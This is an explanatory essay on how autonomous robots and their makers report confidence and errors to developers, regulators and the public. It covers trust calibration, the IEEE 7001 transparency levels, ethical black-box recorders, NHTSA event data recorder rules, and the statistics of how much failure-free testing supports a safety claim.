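# Confidence and Error Reporting for Autonomous Robots: What Developers, Regulators and the Public Need in Order to Trust Them

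## Confidence, errors and the three parties

In robotics, an autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in the physical world without a person directing each one, such as a driverless taxi or a drone that plans its own route. A confidence report states how likely the system is to succeed. It may come from the machine, as a number attached to its next action, or from its makers, as a claim about the whole product. An error report is a record, by the machine or its maker, of what went wrong and what is known about the cause.

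Developers use confidence and error reports to decide whether a prototype is ready, and regulators use them to decide whether a robot may operate or must come off the road. The public, meaning everyone whom a robot affects but who neither builds nor oversees it, has to decide whether to ride in it, live beside it or oppose it. Whether openness about faults helps all three equally depends on what each has to decide, and on what people mean by "confidence", "error" and "trust", which they use in several senses at once.

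### One robot, three kinds of confidence

An invented example helps distinguish the senses. A delivery robot the size of a picnic cooler carries groceries on pavements in a mid-sized town. It has to cross roads to reach most addresses, and some of those roads have no traffic lights. A crossing succeeds if the robot reaches the far kerb without touching anyone, stopping in the carriageway or forcing a vehicle to brake hard.

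A robot waiting to cross a road uses camera and radar data to map the traffic, predicts where each vehicle will be, and computes a 95% chance that it will cross successfully. This estimate applies only to that crossing. The software is well calibrated at this level if about 95% of the crossings to which it gives a 95% chance succeed. A single failure is little evidence against the estimate, because about one in twenty of those crossings should fail. Calibration alone does not make the estimates useful. Software that gave every crossing a 95% chance, whether it was easy or hard, would be calibrated if 95% of them succeeded, but it would not help anyone choose which crossings to refuse.

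The company has also run 3,000 test crossings without a failure. From this a statistician can state, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 crossings. Here the 95% belongs to the method of testing and to no crossing in particular: if the true failure rate were one in 1,000 or worse, a clean run of that length would turn up at most 5% of the time. (This assumes that the crossings are independent and all carry the same risk, which real streets do not guarantee.)

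The company has to argue that the result also holds on the town's own streets in November. To do so, it has to show that the test roads resembled the real ones, that nobody changed the software after the last test, and that the robot stops safely if a camera fails. When people say they are confident that a robot is safe, they often mean that this argument is strong. Engineers call such a structured argument, together with its evidence, a safety case, and there is no natural way to express its strength as a percentage. A reviewer may accept the arithmetic of the 3,000 crossings and still find the case weak because every crossing took place in dry weather.

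A press officer could accurately write "95% confident" about either the kerbside estimate or the test result. A reader who confused the two would misjudge the robot's failure rate by a factor of fifty.

The different kinds of confidence also reach different people. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to inform users' trust in machines, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) separate "hard" assurances, the structured evidence that engineers collect for certification, from "soft" ones, the signals a machine gives to influence how much its user trusts it. Test results and safety cases are hard assurances. The kerbside number becomes a soft assurance when somebody puts it on an operator's screen. Israelsen and Ahmed note that hard assurances often mean little to users. The people nearest the robot are therefore left with the evidence that is easiest to make look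 better than it is.

### How one crossing goes wrong

Suppose the robot sets off and a car has to brake hard. In everyday speech, this could be called a fault, an error or a failure. The engineering definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which treats the three as links in a causal chain. A failure is an event in which a system's delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

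The fault in this case is a rule in the tracking software that deletes any vehicle the sensors have lost for more than half a second. A programmer wrote it to clear away phantom objects, and on open roads it does no harm, so in the taxonomy's terms it is dormant. At the kerb, the parked van hides an approaching car for 0.8 seconds, and the fault becomes active when the rule deletes the car. The resulting error is a map that shows an empty lane. Nobody on the pavement could notice the error yet, and often it would cause no failure. If the robot had been waiting for a pedestrian to pass, the car would have reappeared on the map and the error would have gone. But the robot rolls into the road, which is a failure the driver can see.

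The 95% estimate came from the same map. An error that removes a car from the map also removes the reason for doubt, so a robot's confidence tends to be least informative about the errors it has not detected. Avizienis and colleagues call these latent errors, and count an error as detected once a message or signal indicates it. A separate radar check might have produced such a signal here. In their terms, a failure is signalled if the user receives a warning and unsignalled otherwise, and a warning without a failure is a false alarm. If the robot reaches the far kerb and its log shows a normal delivery, the failure is unsignalled, and the driver's memory may be the only record of it.

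The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter to readers of error reports because they make the cause a matter of someone's judgment. The company may name the half-second rule. An investigator may go further back, to a manager's decision to save money by leaving out a second radar, which the taxonomy would class as a deliberate but non-malicious fault. Or the robot may have met its specification in full, but the people who wrote the specification never thought of parked vans. Avizienis and colleagues count that as a failure too, with the fault in the specification. They concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and the customer whose groceries arrived on time saw no failure.

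Knowledge of the chain from fault to error to failure is unevenly spread. The driver sees the failure, a log may record the error, and finding the fault usually requires the code and a way to replay the event. Even these may not be enough, because most of the development faults that remain in large software are what the taxonomy calls "elusive", meaning that they depend on rare combinations of conditions that engineers struggle to reproduce. A report that describes only the failure is useful for counting failures but does little to help engineers fix the fault.

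### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose terms much later work has adopted, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour that often accompanies trust, but not always. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on.

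Trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) further divides it into the trustworthiness a system actually has and the trustworthiness people perceive in it. Engineers can build actual trustworthiness, but they cannot program trust, because people base it on whatever cues they have. People may well trust a robot with a friendly voice and bad brakes more than a plain robot that always stops.

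Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit. They also use the term resolution for how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a pedestrian trusts a delivery robot equally on a quiet lane and on a dual carriageway, her trust has poor resolution, even if it is about right on average.

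Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots*, cite a definition under which a person overtrusts a robot when they underestimate the chance that it will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both. They distinguish this from complacency, which is a lapse of vigilance. For example, a remote operator who stops watching the screens is complacent, while a cyclist who rides in front of the robot because she assumes it has detected her is overtrusting it, even if she is alert.

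Calibrated trust, in the useful sense, is reliance that matches what a system can do, so it is better judged by people's behaviour than by the trust they report. Israelsen and Ahmed point to an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised users' reported trust without a corresponding change in their behaviour. A company could therefore publish its error rates and see its trust scores rise without changing how people act around its robots.

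Even this fits the bystander badly, because the driver who had to brake never chose to rely on the robot. Avizienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", which covers her because they allow that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling, where a party has no alternative.

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for AI. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) sets out five components of trust between people: confidence that the other will do something, belief in their competence, vulnerability to their actions, the possibility of betrayal, and a motive of goodwill or obligation. He argues that AI systems can meet the first three, but today's cannot meet the last two because they have no emotions and cannot be held responsible, so people can only rely on them. He also thinks that talk of trusting AI does harm by diverting responsibility from the people who make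 and use it. In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier similarly argues that people will mistake AI services for friends, that companies will exploit the confusion, and that governments should regulate the organisations that control AI.

Everett and colleagues reply that, even if the philosophers are right, people do treat such systems as things they can trust. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This supports using the word "trust" in psychology, but it doesn't answer Ryan's point about responsibility. Nobody can hold a delivery robot to account for a bad crossing. The 95% on the screen is in practice a statement by the company that wrote the software, and the company should answer for it.

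### What each party has to decide

The developer decides whether to release a version or hold it back for repair. People get hurt if it is released too early, and Malle, Fischer and colleagues write in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* that firms which oversell their robots face frustrated users, terrible reviews and lawsuits. But a developer that waits too long runs out of money, and a worse robot may take over the pavement in the meantime. To make this decision, the developer wants nearly all the information about confidence and errors, including latent errors found later and crossings where the estimate was 60% and nothing happened.

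A regulator decides whether to permit a robot and, later, whether to let the fleet keep running or recall it. A wrong permit injures people who never agreed to the risk. A wrong refusal also does harm, but there is no record of the deliveries it prevented. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, asks whether full transparency about autonomous vehicles with many deaths a year is better than much less transparency with far fewer deaths. If a vehicle passes safety tests like those for aircraft autopilots, and accidents prove extremely rare in practice, he thinks it may make sense to proceed without full understanding. This is reasonable, but the regulator can learn how rare accidents are only after the vehicles are on the road, too late for the initial permit decision, and only if errors are reported honestly.

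Members of the public use the robot, put up with it or campaign against it. People who trust it too much may step into its path or let it in where it should not go. Malle and colleagues mention a study in which people were willing to unlock a university dormitory for a talking robot that seemed to have the authority of a food-delivery agent. Too little trust can deprive someone who cannot carry shopping of a service that works. One party's mistake can also lead to another's. Malle and colleagues warn that a few oversold robots that cause serious harm could destroy consumer trust and lead to stifling regulation, and the public would then lose real benefits.

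Users and operators do not fit neatly into these three parties. A customer who orders groceries belongs with the public, although she chose the robot and the pedestrian outside her door did not. A remote operator who watches twenty robots and can stop any of them belongs with the company, because overseeing them is the job. But in the two seconds before a crossing, the operator, like a user, has only a signal on a screen and must decide whether to rely on it. The firm that runs the fleet may not be the firm that built it, and it shares the developer's decision about release. Care homes and hospitals involve even more people. In *Robots and Transparency*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) list the managers who choose a robot, the staff who work with it, the relatives who decide about a patient's contact with it, and the patient.

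### Transparency for whom

The idea that these groups need different information can be traced to Weller's 2017 workshop paper, which lists eight aims of transparency. A developer wants to debug and improve the system. A user wants to understand what the system is doing well enough to predict it in unforeseen circumstances, and to know the reason for a particular decision in order to challenge it. Society wants to become comfortable with the system's strengths and limits. An expert, perhaps a regulator, wants to audit the system's decisions after an incident such as a crash, and somebody has to monitor the system and test it against safety standards. The remaining two aims serve the deployer, which owns and releases the system. It wants to keep users comfortable so that they go on using the system, and to lead them into some action, such as a purchase.

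Felzmann and colleagues rearranged Weller's list for robots as a table with a row for each group, which resembles the thinking behind IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Their table leaves out one of Weller's aims, monitoring and testing for safety standards. This is a serious omission for a regulator, who can use a crash audit to decide on a recall but must decide whether to permit a robot before there is any crash to audit. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) applied the same list to medicine and concluded that each aim requires different information, communicated in a different way. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) reported similar answers from interviews with builders of multi-agent language-model systems, who do not work on robots. Those in compliance-heavy work wanted material for audits, while one participant thought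 users gain more from a summary of purpose and outcomes than from technical detail.

Weller also points out that an explanation may benefit someone other than its audience. He describes a 1978 experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library copier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in. This rose to 94% when they gave a real reason (they were in a rush) and 93% when they gave an empty one (they had to make copies). The setting is very different, but a company that tells pedestrians "our robot crosses only when it is confident" may be giving a similarly empty reason. Accuracy only partly solves this problem, because a deployer can choose, from many faithful explanations, the one that suits it. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) adds that well-meaning firms can confuse people by telling them too much.

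Openness can cause problems even when everyone is honest. Weller notes that full detail makes a system easier to game. For example, a teenager who knows exactly what makes a delivery robot stop can keep it stuck at the kerb. Felzmann and colleagues report mixed results from studies of robots, some of which found that transparency worsened people's view of the machine. They describe lower user trust as a risk for industry, but it is a loss for the public only if the earlier trust was deserved.

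### What the evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether reports of confidence and error improve these decisions. A standard records what its drafters thought each audience ought to learn. Statistical theory gives the number of crossings needed to justify a claim, provided the tests resemble later use. Tests of robots that predict their own failures can show whether the confidence a robot reports at the kerb is reliable. Experiments on people can isolate how an admitted doubt or mistake affects reliance, though the volunteers usually have little to lose. Crash reports from automated vehicles count failures on real roads, but calculating a rate also requires the distance driven and consistent reporting across companies. Injury and malfunction records cover surgical, industrial and other robots, but omit unreported cases. An investigation of one crash can trace the failure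 back to the fault and establish who knew what, and when, but can't show how common such cases are. Surveys and interviews show what people say they want to know, which may differ from what would change their behaviour at the kerb.

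## What standards require each party to be told

Several standards touch on what a robot's maker should disclose, but IEEE 7001-2021 sets separate requirements for each audience. It was published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body whose standards are binding only when a law or contract refers to them. The final text, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), appeared in March 2022. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), published the summer before, explains the drafters' reasoning. It summarizes the draft, so the final wording may differ in places.

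### Transparency as a checklist

In a survey that Winfield and colleagues cite, 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle. But each defines it differently and vaguely, so an engineer can't test a robot against these definitions. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and understandable to the stakeholder.

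No instrument can measure transparency the way a meter measures energy consumption, so the drafters defined a scale from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each level requires a property, such as a manual or a data logger, and an assessor checks whether the robot demonstrably has it. Level 1 is roughly what well-designed robots already offer. The higher levels are meant to challenge designers, and some need techniques that are still being researched.

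For users, level 1 is a manual that explains how the robot will behave in different situations, and level 2 presents the manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?" At level 4 it can answer "what would you do if...?", so someone in a care home could ask what it would do if she fell. The draft leaves level 5 for users undefined. Lawyers and expert witnesses get evidence about the company: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance processes and, at level 4, audit trails for all of these.

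The paper gives the investigators' scale in full, but for the public and certifiers it numbers only some levels, partly through its worked examples.

| Level | Public and bystanders | Safety certifiers | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People are unlikely to mistake the system for anything but a machine, and it identifies itself at the start of an interaction | Documents show how the maker verified and validated the system, with at least a technical specification | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, for playback |
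| 2 | Physical cues show where the sensors are, and public information explains what data the robot stores and why | The robot has a certificate against a safety standard, and certifiers can read how the maker validated it | A logger records sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with date and time |
| 3 | – | Certifiers also receive a high-level model or simulation of the robot | The logger follows an open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
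| 4 | – | – | The logger also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | – | – | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |
| Higher, unnumbered | Warnings, and further information about data the system collects | Source code, everything needed to repeat the tests, and the origin of any training data | – |

### A vacuum cleaner and a teddy bear

A company can use the scales to write a transparency specification before it builds a robot, or to assess the robot afterwards. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the first use with nextVac, a fictional maker of domestic robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes. The company visits such places and talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then picks a level for each group and records its reasons. Next, it produces an initial product design, puts it through an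 ethical risk assessment, and repeats the cycle until the product is feasible and the risks are acceptable.

nextVac settles on levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, level 3 for certifiers, level 3 for investigators and level 4 for lawyers. These choices become design requirements. Level 3 for investigators, for instance, means that the cleaner needs a logger that records its high-level decisions. The company also has to justify what it leaves out. It decides against a "why did you do that?" function because the cleaner has few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. It decides against logging reasons because the cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn.

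I expect an investigator would object to the last of these, and the delivery robot from the previous section shows why. That robot also had few behaviours (wait, cross, stop), and its fault, the half-second rule for deleting lost vehicles, came from a programmer, not from learning. A level 3 log would record that the robot decided to cross, but not that it did so because its map showed an empty lane. nextVac also promises that its log will contain no personal data. But the investigators' levels are cumulative, so level 3 includes a device that plays back the situation around the robot, and on a hospital ward most of that playback would show people.

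The assessment example is a different product, an internet-connected teddy bear called RoboTED with cameras for eyes and a chatbot. It scores 1 and 2 for users, because parents get a manual and both parents and children get an interactive online guide. It scores 1 for the public because it says it is a robot when it wakes. It scores 2 for certifiers because it has a certificate under the European standard for electric toys, 2 for investigators because it has a data logger, and 2 for lawyers because it has had an ethical risk assessment. The original design had no logger. The risk assessment found that this made accidents almost impossible to investigate and advised adding one, and the scoring assumes that the maker did so.

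These scores record which features are present, but they do not measure how safe the bear is or whether parents read the manual. The threshold for compliance is also very low. A robot needs only level 1 for a single group, so one with an adequate user manual and nothing else would pass. The drafters say it is misleading to state only that a system complies, and they want the maker to give the whole profile of scores instead.

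### Where the developer and the 95% go missing

Certifiers, who act before a permit is granted, and investigators, who act after a crash, together cover most of a regulator's work. Users and bystanders belong to the public. Lawyers fit none of the three parties, since they may act for an injured pedestrian or for the company. The certifiers' scale covers testing against safety standards, which Felzmann and colleagues' table left out. None of the five groups includes an official who monitors a working fleet between the permit and the first serious crash. That official needs incident counts across many robots, which in the United States come from a separate instrument, the Standing General Order on crash reports.

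Under the draft standard, developers provide information. They are among the people who apply the standard, along with builders and operators, while the stakeholders are those who benefit from it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) also counts developers among the parties with a stake in a system's trustworthiness. Leaving developers off the draft's list of stakeholders is defensible, because a company needs no standard to get access to its own code. Its engineers would still benefit from the investigators' logger. After the bad crossing, a level 2 log would show them the car disappearing behind the van, and a level 4 log would add the robot's recorded reason for crossing, which was that the lane was empty. The logs would lead them to the error in the map, but they would still have to find the half-second rule in the software.

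The logged reason is also false, although nobody meant to deceive. The draft's definition excludes both false and deceptive information, but a robot can only report the reason it acted on. Winfield and colleagues mention a related dispute among the drafters over whether explanations are desirable at all, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and may add errors that a plain log would not.

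The requirements cover confidence less well than error. None of the levels that the paper spells out requires a robot to state how likely it is to succeed. The definition concerns the causes of behaviour, so a robot at level 3 for users must explain why it crossed but need not disclose that it estimated a 95% chance of success. The drafters want transparency to "calibrate" users' confidence by making the robot predictable. That is not enough, because a user may know exactly when a delivery robot will try to cross without knowing how often it fails. Among the examples, RoboTED's manual comes closest to telling users how far they can rely on a robot, since it warns parents against over-trusting the toy.

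The higher levels in the certifiers' column may include test metrics and benchmarks, so failure rates could appear there. The 3,000 clean test crossings would belong there too, but nothing in the public's column would require anyone to tell pedestrians about them. This omission is common among standards. Chance and colleagues complain that existing standards take little account of uncertainty, and that most assume a product's requirements are fixed before it goes into service.

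### The recorder that investigators depend on

Levels 2 to 5 for investigators all depend on a data logger. Winfield and Jirotka proposed one for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), modelled on the flight recorder, which larger aircraft have carried since 1958. They argued that without one, investigators could not discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and nobody could establish responsibility. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a box that stores the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning as well as ordinary sensor data, which alone would not be enough to show an investigator how the robot reached a wrong decision. The paper leaves open which data to keep, how often to record them, for how long, and how to protect privacy.

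*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) is a draft open standard for a module that stores time-stamped records from a robot and overwrites the oldest when its memory is full. Data flow only from the robot to the module, so the module cannot affect what the robot does. Some fields record what the controller ordered each motor to do and what the motor did, and a mismatch between the two is evidence of an error. Others hold sensor readings, camera frames, sound clips, and a code for each decision with the reason for it. One compulsory field gives the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the developers of the idea had already built and tested versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

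Most of the fields are optional. In the records of what the robot did, only the clock time and bookkeeping entries such as a checksum are compulsory, so a recorder could conform to the standard without logging any decisions. Making some fields optional is sensible, because a robot without touch sensors has no touch data to store. Making the decision and its reason optional is harder to defend, because the recorder is meant to show why things happened.

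The draft also has no field for confidence. A maker could record the kerbside 95% in one of the spare fields that the draft leaves for manufacturers to define, but if it doesn't, nobody can check the software's calibration later. Adding a confidence field seems to me the easiest way to improve the draft, because any robot that uses confidence to make decisions already has the number.

Cars have for years carried a simpler device, the event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and throttle position when a crash or an airbag triggers it. US rules have required it to keep the five seconds before the crash, at two readings a second. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, found that this was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres at junctions or when a car leaves the road. In December 2024 it raised the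 requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which gives about 200 readings of each quantity instead of 10.

The new requirement was to apply to cars built from September 2027. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule published in May, delayed it after manufacturers petitioned. A quarter of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small makers. NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry between $36 million and $90 million. The campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety objected that over 99% of vehicles already have recorders and that the change needs only minor software work and a little more memory. The carmakers' association replied in effect that the original date might have led some firms to disable their recorders. This would be lawful, because the rule applies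 only to vehicles with recorders.

More readings will help to reconstruct how a car moved, but they will not show whether an automated driving system had detected the pedestrian. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* makes this complaint about the recorders in driverless cars, whose data showed what had gone wrong but not why. An IEEE vehicle-technology group asked NHTSA to adopt another standard, IEEE 1616.1, for recorders that distinguish human from machine driving. A car's recorder is triggered by a crash, so it would normally keep nothing about the driver who braked hard and avoided hitting the delivery robot. An ethical black box would keep a record of that near miss until it overwrote the data.

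### O'Neill's objection

The people behind these measures expected them to produce trust. Alan Winfield, the roboticist named first on the standard, wrote in a blog post about the project that transparency is a foundational requirement for public trust, but added that trust also needs accountability. The IEEE Standards Association is less guarded and predicts that trust will grow once society is assured that the design of these systems is transparent.

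The philosopher Onora O'Neill had disputed this kind of inference in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that public institutions had become much more open but people did not trust them more. Openness removes secrecy, but deception is what destroys trust, and companies can also deceive people in what they publish. Someone who knows that everything will become public may also write more evasively. On her view, people need to be able to judge whether a claim is true and whether its source is reliable, and more information can make this harder.

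Setting separate levels for each audience partly answers the objection. Bystanders don't have to read source code, and experts get material they can use to check the company's claims. The definition also requires honesty, but the test at each level is whether a feature is present, so a flattering manual can still pass.

A reader of Winfield's post made a point close to O'Neill's, that people want safe food but don't go to watch it being made, and assume the right agencies are checking. If this is right, the public's trust in a delivery robot should depend more on its score on the certifiers' scale than on its score on the public's scale. But the standard treats the scores as independent, so a company can do well on the public's scale and offer certifiers nothing. I think the levels address O'Neill's point only where a company or a law sets the expert levels high and someone outside the company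 uses the information they require.

### Who uses the standard

There is little public sign that robot makers or regulators have adopted IEEE 7001. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey, both list it in their references, so researchers know of it. IEEE runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, that covers transparency among other subjects, but being certified does not mean a system has been assessed against the five scales.

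At least one experiment has used IEEE 7001. In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* (Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2024), 146 people shopped for a drill in a mock hardware store where the sales assistant was a robot controlled throughout by a hidden operator. In one of the five conditions, the researchers put up explanatory signs that followed the standard. They were collecting data on emotions, so they did not test whether the standard's levels help anyone.

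The standard lacks such a test. Its levels rest on expert judgement, and the choice of five was a compromise between drawing fine distinctions and keeping the levels far enough apart for an assessor to distinguish. The drafters' two worked examples are both fictional, and the drafters report no trial in which a higher level led users to rely on a robot more sensibly or investigators to find a cause faster. They also cite a study in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model, so a higher level could lead users to rely on a robot less sensibly.

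## How much testing justifies how much confidence

IEEE 7001 gives certifiers access to a maker's test results but does not specify how many tests are needed. Statistical methods can give that number if the maker states its claim precisely and the tests resemble later use. The simplest case is the delivery robot, whose 3,000 crossings without a failure supported the claim that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 crossings.

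### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the robot fails at each crossing with the same unknown probability p, and that one crossing has no effect on the next. The chance of n clean crossings in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a run that clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

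The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n. With 300 clean crossings the company can claim "below 1%", but it needs about 300,000 to claim "below 1 in 100,000". Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% replaces the 3 with 4.6, which requires about 50% more testing, while lowering the claimed limit tenfold requires ten times as much.

Twenty robots that each cross 100 roads a day would need 150 days to make 300,000 crossings. If the company updates the software every 30 days, each version makes at most 60,000 crossings, and the lowest failure rate the company can claim from failure-free crossings alone is about 1 in 20,000.

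### How the assumptions break

Crossings are not independent if they share conditions. Suppose the company collected its 3,000 crossings over 30 days, and that the light and traffic made all of a day's crossings succeed or fail together. It would then have only 30 independent results, and the limit would be 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Results from real streets fall somewhere in between. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates the lowest confidence that clean tests justify when an assessor has some doubt about independence. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence rises at first but then falls, eventually towards zero, because flawed software would also produce a very long clean run if conditions stayed easy.

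The test crossings must also resemble the crossings in the town. Suppose the robot fails at 2% of crossings where a parked van blocks its view and never fails elsewhere. If vans stand at one test crossing in 100, the robot has a better than even chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure. In a town where vans stand at one crossing in five, it would fail at about four crossings in 1,000, four times the limit the company claimed.

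The third assumption, that the software stays the same, fails whenever the company fixes something. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list conceded in December 2025, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that such assumptions are normally wrong, but still found the calculation useful. When a company's evidence would be too thin even if every assumption held, there is no need to debate whether they do.

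### When the robot has failed

Suppose the robot fails at two of 10,000 crossings. Its true failure rate could be lower or much higher than the observed 2 in 10,000, because the number of failures in a test depends partly on chance. If failures are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k failures as e^(−m) m^k / k!, where m is the expected number.

The exact 95% interval for m runs from 0.24 to 7.22. If m were 0.24, a robot would have two or more failures only 2.5% of the time. If m were 7.22, it would have two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The true failure rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 1,400.

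The usual shortcut, a normal approximation, gives 2 ± 2.8. This range includes impossible negative values, and its upper end is a third too low, which is dangerous. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes this objection to well-known estimates by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and the firms Mobileye and Volvo. All three used the normal distribution to calculate how many billions of miles would prove a driverless car safer than a human driver.

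A failure also increases the number of crossings needed to support the original claim. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 crossings with no failures, 4,750 with one or 6,300 with two. It has to choose one of these plans before it starts, because continuing until the total looks good gives a bad robot several chances to pass.

After a failure has been repaired, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the repair changed nothing, than to start again from zero, as the engineers will want to do. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites this result from a 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright.

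### Rates too low to test

These numbers are manageable for a robot whose typical failure is to make a car brake, but not where a failure can kill many people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used a typical aviation requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails about once in ten billion hours. To see a first failure would take, on average, over a million years of testing with one copy, or 114,000 years with ten copies, which Butler and Finelli thought was about as many as anyone could usually afford.

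They also considered whether the drop in failure rate during debugging could replace the missing tests. In an earlier experiment, testers had removed bugs from a program one at a time, and its failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years.

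Redundancy can make failures much rarer if the redundant parts fail independently. Two separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would then fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates, and that experiments with separately written programs gave reason to doubt it. The delivery robot's camera and radar trackers may both lose the same car behind a van.

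Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that confidence in very high reliability has to come at least partly from something other than observed safe operation. A short calculation shows how little confidence a clean record justifies by itself. Suppose that, before any tests, every failure probability from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n clean crossings, the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half.

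The best-known application to cars came from RAND. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The zero-failure formula then gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require data on 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more frequent, so a few million miles without one are enough.

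The figure of 275 million miles depends on what counts as one event. It counts deaths, which are not independent because a single crash can kill several people. The blog Driverless Future counts fatal crashes instead and arrives at 291 million miles. This difference matters less than the fact that a company would have to freeze its software for the whole testing period.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody can prove this kind of safety by test driving before release.

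### Choosing difficult tests

Most of the industry prefers to test chosen scenarios, such as a child stepping out between parked cars, often in simulation. This finds some faults sooner, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that it gives testers no obvious time to stop and no estimate of the remaining risk. The paper also cites an old study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team that looks for unusual scenarios may fix many such bugs and barely improve safety, whereas ordinary driving tends to expose the faults that cause failures most often.

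Scenario tests can still support a claim about the overall rate if the company knows how common each scenario is. If the robot passes 300 crossings with a parked van, its failure rate there is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If 5% of the town's crossings have a parked van, failures at those crossings add at most 1 failure per 2,000 crossings to the overall rate. The robot would have needed about 6,000 ordinary crossings to encounter 300 parked vans by chance.

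*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews many ways to reduce road testing. It starts with an example from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned. In the example, an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, and a Poisson calculation converts that limit into the test distance required. Every method reviewed had gaps, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

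### Using what the company knew before the tests

Before a robot first crosses a public street, its makers have run simulations, reviewed the code and tested the brakes. Bayesian inference can take this evidence into account. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify every detail of the prior, and when testing produces few or no failures, those details can determine the answer.

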